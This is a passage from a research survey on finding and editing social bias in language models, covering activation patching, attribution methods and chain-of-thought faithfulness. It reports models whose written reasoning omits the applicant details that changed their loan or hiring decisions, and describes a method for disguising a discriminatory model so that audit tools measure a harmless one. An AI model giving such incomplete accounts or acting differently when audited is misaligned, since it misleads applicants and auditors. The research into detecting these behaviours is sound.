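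The choice of measure also matters. The guide recommends measures based on logarithms, because the effects of different parts tend to add up on that scale but not as probabilities. For example, suppose that "she" and "he" are the only possible answers and that two parts of the network each add 2 to the log-odds of "she" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "he"). If the corrupted run starts at −4, "she" has a probability of 2%. Restoring either part raises it to 12%, and restoring both raises it to 50%. Measured by probability, each part alone seems to account for about a fifth of the effect, although together they account for all of it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found such a difference in GPT-2 XL, where one word of a sentence looked much more important when the effects of the same patches were measured by probability.

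### "He" and "she" in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of studying gender bias. Many researchers had been training small classifiers to predict a property such as gender from a model's activations. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the model affect its output.

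One method for locating a bias comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron can have the same role as the aspirin, because the input changes the neuron, which then changes the output. A language model is also easier to study than a patient, since a researcher can run it on the same sentence with and without the treatment.

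In an example from Vig and colleagues, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Changing "nurse" to "man" made the ratio more than 90 times as large. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".

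Most of the effect passed through a small share of the neurons and attention heads. Some of these parts amplified one another, and larger models showed larger effects. But "man" is male by definition, while "nurse" is female only by stereotype. A neuron that responds to swapping these words may be processing gender in general, including the fact that a man is a "he". This was a serious problem for attempts to remove the bias.

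### A patient's gender and a patient's race

Patching can change what a model writes as well as the probabilities it assigns. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked a version of OLMo 7B to describe patients with particular diseases. In its descriptions, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were female, as were 94% of those with multiple sclerosis. The real shares are about 64% and 76%, according to American studies.

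The researchers took activations for the word "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them to the point where the model read the end of the disease's name. They tried one layer at a time, copying only the activations from the blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Layer 18, near the middle of the network, had the strongest effect. Copying the activations at their original strength did not change the patients' gender, but doubling them made every patient male. The text stayed fluent and, in the example they print, the medical history hardly changed.

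Patching in activations for the word "prostate" also changed the gender, even outside medicine. A strengthened patch did so in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nurse or secretary, where the model had written "she". The model apparently represents "male" in much the same way whether the text contains the word or mentions a disease that implies it.

Having to double the activations weakens the result a little, because doubling may put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. The experiment shows that layer 18 can control the patient's gender, but not that it normally does.

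The model's information about race was more scattered across its layers than its information about gender. It described too many patients with hepatitis B as Asian and too many with sarcoidosis as Black. Layer 4, an early layer, and layers 18 to 20 all affected the race the model gave a patient, but patching any one of them had less effect than patching had on gender, even with amplification. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. A developer who edited only the most important layer would therefore probably leave part of a racial bias in place.

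### Editing the directions for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they didn't have to choose one. Their study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first shows why an edit might be necessary. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates below about 2%.

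The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three commercial models of the time, showed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached up to 12% and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

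To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. At each layer, they averaged the activations for White people and for Black people and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each entry of the result by how much that activation normally varies, and scaled the whole to length 1. This gives a direction $u$. The projection $v \cdot u$ then measures how far a set of activations $v$ leans towards one group. If $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, the edit is

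$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

For example, if White names average 4 along this direction and Black names average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves a résumé at 4.2 and a résumé at 1.8 to 3, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every word and every layer, each time the model ran. In preliminary tests, setting the projection to zero instead damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

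In the main tests, the edit brought these gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also helped when the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni group, either at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but if those had caused the gap, an edit along a direction for race should not have reduced it much.

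Karvonen and Marks's edit almost removed the bias, although they didn't know how the models had learned it. They used none of the models' training data. They tested one explanation, that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were prompting the models to favour Black and female candidates. The gaps were about as large after they deleted those phrases, and the cause is still unknown.

The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could test it only on open-weight models. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can write a better instruction but cannot make the edit unless the developer offers it. The tests also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most left out the job description that a real employer would supply.

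### Stereotypes and facts about gender

Removing a model's information about gender does little harm when the model is choosing whom to interview, but a model needs that information to write about medicine or to use the right pronoun for somebody's sister. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether gender stereotypes can be removed from a model without removing facts about gender. Their benchmark contains stereotyped prompts, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", and factual ones, such as "The sister is nice, isn't".

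The researchers first looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that can produce a behaviour largely on its own. For each kind of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The circuits for stereotypes and facts overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit that inferred gender from stereotypes also recovered all of the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun.

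Some of this overlap is unsurprising. Both kinds of prompt end in the same few words, such as "she" or "female", so both circuits must include the parts that produce those words. Circuits also transferred better between prompts with the same kind of answer. The overlap could therefore come partly from the parts that produce the answer, and the parts that handle the stereotype earlier in the network could be more separate.

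In a more practical test, Veloso and Schütze picked the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers about gender and silenced them by setting their activations to zero. The table shows the average probability that Llama gave to the expected answer, the opposite-gender answer, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Neurons silenced | Stereotyped answer to stereotyped prompts | Correct answer to factual prompts |
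|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Silencing 50 neurons lowered stereotyped answers by about 21 points and correct ones by about 12. On the stereotyped prompts, the model moved towards neutral words, which are a reasonable way to refer to a nurse. On the factual prompts, the probability of the wrong gender rose from 7% to 12%. A benchmark containing only stereotyped prompts would show the improvement but not the loss of accuracy on factual ones.

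Veloso and Schütze call stereotypical and factual gender "severely entangled" and silencing neurons an unreliable way to remove bias. Their results support the claim about unreliability better than the claim about entanglement. Silencing the neurons weakened the stereotypes considerably more than the facts, and the researchers had chosen the neurons only for their effect on stereotypes. Choosing neurons that matter for stereotypes but not for facts might separate the two better. Karvonen and Marks's edit may cause similar damage, since they did not test factual gender and a general knowledge test like MMLU would not reveal the loss.

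### Connections that change with the wording

A circuit would be more useful to an auditor if it stayed the same from one sentence to the next. Several studies have checked this by ranking a network's edges, the connections through which one part passes its output to another. Llama 2 7B has 542,257 of them in the usual way of counting, so patching each one separately on 660 prompts would take about 358 million runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, explain that researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects first and patch only the most promising parts. The estimate for a part with activations $a$ is

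$$\left|\nabla_a L \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\right|$$

where $L$ is the measure of bias. Like an influence function, it extends a rate of change in a straight line, so it can be wrong when the change is large.

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) used this estimate to study how GPT-2 and Llama 2 complete sentences about nationalities, such as "Afghan people are so", and about professions. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality sentences hardly changes their meaning, but the most important edges for the two versions barely overlapped. For gender, two different sentences shared many of their important edges. Further training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences, also changed which edges mattered.

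In October 2026, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues reported similar instability for what they call "us versus them" bias (*Localized, unstable, and entangled*). After a prompt such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", models tend to choose more positive words than after the same prompt with "They" in place of "We". The researchers measured this across 165 identities, using a list of words rated for happiness, and ranked the edges in four models.

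The top 300 edges for positive words about "us" and the top 300 for negative words about "them" overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, but by only 33% in Llama 3 8B. After further training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for "us", while Llama 2 7B kept 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its original top edges for "us" but 84% of those for the two biases combined.

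Some of this instability may come from the ranking. If thousands of edges have similar scores, a small change in the network can replace most of the top 300 with little effect on how the network works. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the list varies by chance, but Prama and colleagues studied only one version of each model. Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that stereotypes act in much the same places before and after post-training. Both findings could be true, since a bias might stay in the same layers while using different connections between them.

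Prama and colleagues also describe the bias as sparse, meaning that a small share of the edges carries most of it. The evidence is mixed. Removing the top 5% of edges eliminated most of the total estimated importance. But when the researchers kept only the top 30 edges, the score for "us" differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, so those edges did not reproduce the bias. Patching the top 1% of edges reduced the measured bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama 3, compared with 2% and 10% for random sets of the same size, so the top-ranked edges did matter more than average.

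These patches also badly damaged the models' general abilities, and the researchers conclude that the bias depends on pathways that the models need for language in general. This is uncertain, because patching random edges did similar damage. In Llama 2, patching the top 1% of edges lowered the score on a test of choosing sensible endings by 64%, and patching random edges lowered it by 66%, so patching thousands of edges at once may harm a model whichever edges they are. Chandna and colleagues found much less damage with 3,000 edges in Llama 2. For the sentences that began "As expected,", the bias fell by 35% with almost no loss on two language tests. For one of the sentences about professions, the bias fell by 29% and the test scores fell by about 6%.

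### Bias neurons in four languages

If a model stored a general tendency to stereotype in one set of neurons, silencing those neurons should reduce stereotyping in any language. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, covering seven kinds of bias such as gender, religion and disability. For example, they gave each model the sentence "___ are always too sensitive about things" and compared the probabilities of "Women" and "Men" filling the gap. To score a neuron, they estimated how much the difference between the two probabilities changed as they raised the neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value.

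They then silenced the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, using questions that did not give enough information to answer. On BBQ, a score of 0 means that a model's answers do not lean toward stereotypes.

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Fall in accuracy on knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 10.3 points |
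| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 4.4 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1.5 points |

Llama's bias score fell by 85%, but the model also lost the most accuracy. A model that picked its answers at random would have a bias score close to 0, so some of Llama's drop may come from more random answers. Olmo's 26% reduction is smaller but more convincing, because the model kept nearly all of its knowledge.

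When Gamboa and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each language, any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their top 500. That is far more than the roughly 0.1% expected by chance in a network of Llama's size, but most of the neurons still differed. A search using only English sentences would therefore miss many of the neurons that matter in other languages. The overlap between different kinds of bias ranged higher, from 11.4% to 80.8%.

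The neurons found for English and Chinese tended to overlap most, and those for pairs with Filipino least. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that models store biases differently in languages that are rare in their training data. However, the low overlap could also come from the sentences used to find the neurons, which covered only gender and sexuality in Filipino but more kinds of bias in the other languages.

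### Where a bias can be changed and why it exists

Even the rough location of bias varies from study to study. Chandna and colleagues found the important edges for Llama 2 mostly in its first twelve layers and its last two, while Prama and colleagues found them mostly in layers 16 to 23. In Llama 3.1, most of the neurons that Gamboa and colleagues identified were in the top two layers. These studies looked at different biases with different prompts, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that bias has a single location in a network.

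The choice of measure can also make a bias appear to be located in particular layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated wording affects a model's answers, patched each of 28 layers on 1,034 pairs of prompts and found the strongest effects in layers 0 to 7. It measured the effect by how much the whole set of output probabilities changed. Replacing early activations alters everything the model computes from them, so early layers would probably score high on this measure for almost any difference between two prompts, even one unrelated to bias. The scores were also fairly even, at about 6.5 in the early layers and 5.4 in layer 22.

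Finding where a model carries some information may not show where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), researchers used patching to locate facts in a network, then tried to rewrite those facts by changing parameters in different layers. The choice of layer affected how well the edits worked, but knowing where patching had located the fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

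An invented hiring model shows why a successful edit can leave the origin of a bias unexplained. Suppose that the model scores each applicant as

$$\text{score} = q + w\,r$$

where $q$ stands for qualifications, $r$ is an activation that equals 1 for names from one ethnic group and −1 for names from another, and $w$ is a parameter in a later layer. In the base model, $w$ is 0, so the model represents the applicant's group and ignores it. Preference tuning then raises $w$ to 0.5, which creates a gap of one point between equally qualified applicants.

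Preference tuning created the bias by raising $w$ and left $r$ unchanged. A researcher who sets $r$ to 0 for everyone will still remove the gap, and may therefore report that the bias is located at $r$. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after tuning could reveal the change in $w$, but it would not explain why training raised $w$, since nothing in the finished network shows which preference pairs were responsible.

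Setting $r$ to 0 may be enough for an employer who needs fair decisions immediately. The developer has a further reason to look for the cause, because the next model is likely to learn the same bias if it trains on the same preference pairs. It may do so through different activations, which somebody would then have to find and edit.

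## Do explanations of single decisions reveal the biases behind them?

Searching a network's activations requires access to the network and people who know how to read it. When a model refuses someone a loan, that person usually gets, at most, an explanation of that one decision. In some countries, the law requires the lender to give reasons. The explanation may be a list of the factors that counted most, or reasoning the model wrote. Either can omit a bias that shows up when someone changes one detail of the application and reruns the model.

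### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, income and postcode, and gives the average applicant 40 points and one applicant 90. This applicant's income alone would add 10 points to the average, the postcode alone would add 20, and the two together add 50. The separate effects total only 30, so the other 20 points come from the combination, and it is not obvious how to attribute them to the two inputs.

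Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the points by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results:

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| Postcode first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

For a model with $n$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

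Here $S$ is the set of inputs that come before $j$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the model's average score when the inputs in $S$ have this applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other applications. Twenty inputs give more than a million possible sets, so software estimates the shares from a sample. The best-known version is SHAP. A related method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

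If race is one of the inputs, SHAP can reveal its influence. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) reports that race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05 in a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. When the researchers replaced each person's race with a random one, the value was 0.01.

### When a postcode stands in for race

A lender can leave race out of its model and still treat racial groups differently. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) gives the classic case of redlining, in which lenders formally ignored race but used postcodes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city.

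Suppose a model adds 30 points for living in the north of a city, where 80% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants live. White applicants then score 15 points more on average, even if the two groups are alike in every other way. Shapley values will correctly attribute the points to the postcode, because that is the input the model added them for. Race is not an input, so its share is zero for every applicant, and no explanation will mention it, however many someone reads.

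According to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), discrimination by proxy generally requires that an input correlated with race also help determine the model's output, as the postcode does here.

Some versions of Shapley values try to count such indirect effects. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) applied one to data on criminal defendants, and race received more credit than under the usual version. But someone must first specify which factors influence which others, and a lender who denied that race affects where people live would get a different answer.

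The simplest way to find the 15-point gap is to compare the two groups' average scores. But lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so auditors guess it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that people in mostly Black or mostly White areas are more likely to be assigned to the local majority, whatever their own race. The resulting estimates differed from those based on self-reported race, and some were too large.

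### Explanations designed to hide a bias

The redlining model gives honest explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a company could also build a model whose explanations are misleading. They exploited the fact that both methods run the model on artificial applications, which often combine values that no real person would have. A program can learn to recognise them. If $f$ is a discriminatory model and $\psi$ a harmless one, the company deploys

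$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real application} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Real applicants get the discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers. Their discriminatory models used only race or, for the borrowers, only gender, so an accurate explanation would always have put that factor first. With the disguise, LIME put a harmless factor first for all the defendants and communities tested and for 91% of the borrowers. The disguise was somewhat less effective against SHAP. It moved race or gender out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless model used one factor, but in 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities when that model used two.

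The version built to fool SHAP sometimes mistook real people for artificial ones, and its decisions matched the discriminatory model's in only 75% to 91% of cases. A company that wants to discriminate might accept those mismatches. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) looks for defences, but a regulator who cannot rule out such deception should not accept a clean SHAP report as proof that a model ignores race.

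### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even without any deception, people often read more into these scores than they contain. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that if income has a share of +20, it does not follow that a higher income would have raised the score further.

For example, if a model has only one input, that input gets the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average score, because the shares must add up to that difference. If an applicant earning £40,000 scores 60 and the average is 50, income gets +10. The explanation would be the same whether the score rises or falls as income increases around £40,000.

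The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up as described. It is linear if it gives each input credit for its own effect when the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the comparison data include some values that differ from the applicant's, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to bend differently in different places, as neural networks can.

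Now suppose that a user wants to know which of two things is true of the model near this applicant, for instance that more income raises the score or that it lowers it. The user may apply any rule at all to the shares. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of a correct verdict when the first is true, and the sensitivity its chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

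$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the share any desired value.

The theorem therefore shows that nobody can be sure, from the shares alone and without knowing more about the model, whether changing an input would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Even a share of zero does not prove that the model ignores that input. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about any particular model. It is also stated only for inputs that vary continuously, such as income. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but that would still exclude a yes-or-no box for gender.

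Their experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether each method could identify the direction in which an input pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only small changes to the applicant's data sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

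The theorem does not apply to every question. All these methods correctly describe a model that is a plain weighted sum. The gradient correctly gives the effect of extremely small changes to the input. For larger changes, a user can change the input and rerun the model as often as necessary. In one example with ten inputs and a model whose output changes smoothly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

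### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it often reads like a record of how they decided. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 217 treated the reasoning as a true account of how a model reached its answer.

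Doubts about whether models' explanations reveal their biases go back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and three colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's group rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models argued for it in detail.

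Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, the prompt contained a hint about the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the same study differently, putting the rate for such models below 20%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, since a short text cannot list everything that happened in a large network. They gave three small models hints and found, like others, that at least 80% of the explanations omitted a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced some of these explanations with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the text had influenced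 those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

They also asked for many explanations of the same answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, asking for more explanations hardly helped.

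Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false. For someone looking for bias, though, the omission is the problem. A rejected applicant gets one explanation rather than sixteen, and if it leaves out the factor that decided the case, it is of little use to the applicant, even if the factors it mentions played some part.

### A search for biases that the reasoning does not cite

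Hints and rearranged options are artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked in realistic decisions for unverbalized biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but that its written reasoning does not cite. It tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

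Earlier studies chose in advance which biases to test. In this study, a language model read 30 of the applications for each task, without seeing any decisions, and proposed concepts that might matter, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. A second model rewrote each application in two versions, one that emphasized the concept and one that removed or reversed it. A third model discarded the 42% of concepts whose two versions also differed in other ways. The model being tested then decided on both versions and wrote out its reasoning.

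To decide whether a concept mattered, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs with different decisions. Suppose that 350 out of 2,500 pairs end this way, with 221 approvals for the first version only and 129 for the second only. The effect is $(221 - 129)/2{,}500$, or 3.7 percentage points. If the concept made no difference, either version would be equally likely to win each of the 350 split decisions. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

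$$\chi^2 = \frac{(221-129)^2}{221+129} \approx 24.2$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Testing many concepts makes it more likely that at least one will seem significant by chance, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, a result had to have a probability below 0.0005 to count.

The second condition was that the reasoning cited the concept in no more than 30% of the split decisions. Using the concept as an argument or dismissing it as irrelevant counted as citing it, but just repeating a fact from the application did not.

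The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average size of 3.4 points. The table counts the models that had each kind and gives the range of sizes:

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring Black or other minority applicants | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 points | Spanish skills: 1 model, 4.0 points |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 points | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 points | Good English: 3 models, 2.1–4.8 points; formal style: 2 models, 3.3–4.4 points; minority religion: 1 model, 3.7 points |
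| University | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 points | None |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every bias about race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, which may surprise readers who expect models to repeat old patterns of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks had found biases in the same directions using the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction of a bias could partly reflect other things that change along with a name. Their hiring test also covered only one job, in software engineering.

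In the religion case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed.

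In another pair of applications, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model found the income implausible for a janitor and raised possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called this a "strong income level" and approved the loan. In the split decisions for this concept, the model cited ethnicity 1.7% of the time. Each explanation is sensible on its own, so a reader would need to see both to suspect bias.

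The 30% threshold is a little unfair to the models. Their answers involve some randomness, so a few decisions would have differed even between two identical applications, and in those cases there was no bias to report. Split decisions made up 5% to 20% of pairs. At 20%, a bias of 1.5 percentage points needs to account for only 7.5% of the split decisions, so a model could cite the concept every time it mattered and still fall below 30%. This problem doesn't affect the two loan examples. By the same calculation, religion must have decided at least 18% of the split cases and ethnicity at least 30%, well above the rates at which the model cited them.

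The evidence for the smaller biases may also look weaker than it is. For a third of the 52, the reported margin of error includes zero, probably because the formula used to calculate it treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a Gemma model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and never classified an open one as secret. It can still miss real biases because it tests only the possible biases that a language model proposes.

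Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases, partly because its responses mention demographics so often. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In university admissions, its responses sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit for diversity, which discloses a reason for the decision. In loan decisions, they tended to mention the background and describe it as irrelevant. The study counts both as citing the concept, but if the background did change the decision, calling it irrelevant is worse than not mentioning it.

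### Training models to name what influenced them

Several groups have tried to train models to report what influenced them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66 in two 8-billion-parameter models. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other.

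Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. For questions with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, a measure combining correct detections and correct all-clears rose by about 35 points. For more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points, and the training did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

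Most users read the answer and skip the reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October, therefore asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer relied on. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four attempts without it. A model's score is the average of two shares, the influential suggestions that it names and the other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the first kind and left out 77% of the second, which gives

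$$\frac{0.55 + 0.77}{2} = 0.66$$

None of the other ten leading models scored higher, and guessing would score 0.50. Most models rarely reported any influence from the suggestion. GPT-5 mini often reported it, but did so almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line. Their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of questions used for the eleven leading models, the fine-tuned models scored lower, at around 0.80, but still outperformed all eleven. Training a model to report influence in its reasoning did not have this effect. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final line, which left its users no better informed.

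Even the trained models are not reliable enough to replace a test. One of them was wrong in about one in six responses across several kinds of information. Training it only on users' suggestions made it worse at reporting its reliance on the output of software tools (it scored 0.53 instead of 0.72). None of the three studies tested a social bias. If the skill transfers this poorly, a developer may have to know about a bias already and include it in the training before a model will report it.

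### Testing with paired inputs

All three training methods test what influenced an answer by running the model with and without the information. A paired-input test similarly runs the same model on two versions of a job or loan application that differ in one detail. If the model consistently favors one version across many pairs, that detail caused the difference. This conclusion does not depend on the model's reasoning, Shapley values or access to the network, so Arcuschin and colleagues could show that commercial models had biases their explanations did not reveal.

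The auditor has to vary an input that the model uses. The redlining model doesn't take race as an input, so changing an applicant's race would have no effect, but changing the postcode would. The altered applications must also look real, or a company could detect them with the trick that Slack and colleagues used against SHAP.

A gap across thousands of applications does not show that bias decided any particular one. With an effect of 3.7 points, most rejected applicants would have been rejected anyway. To learn more about one case, an auditor can run the application many times with each religion. If the model approves it 70% of the time with one religion and 40% with the other, religion affected that applicant's chances.

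None of this reveals where the bias came from. Two hiring models could give the same answers to all 10,000 pairs of résumés even if one learned its preference from word patterns in pretraining and the other from a reward. The test uses only inputs and outputs, so it could not tell these models apart. That would require earlier checkpoints or retraining.

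## Is interpretability keeping pace with the growth of models?

Methods that look inside a network have more to examine with each generation of models, whereas a test with paired résumés works the same way on a small model and a very large one. Keeping pace could mean explaining a steady share of each model's computation, needing no more time for each explanation, or continuing to find problems that nobody had told researchers about. The last matters most for tracing a bias. Explanations have become much quicker to produce, but they still cover only part of what a model does, and simpler methods have often done better in direct comparisons.

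### Sparse autoencoders

Neural networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In an early image model, for example, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept across many neurons.

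A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It turns the activations $a$ at one point in the model into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

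The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two penalties. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and label it.

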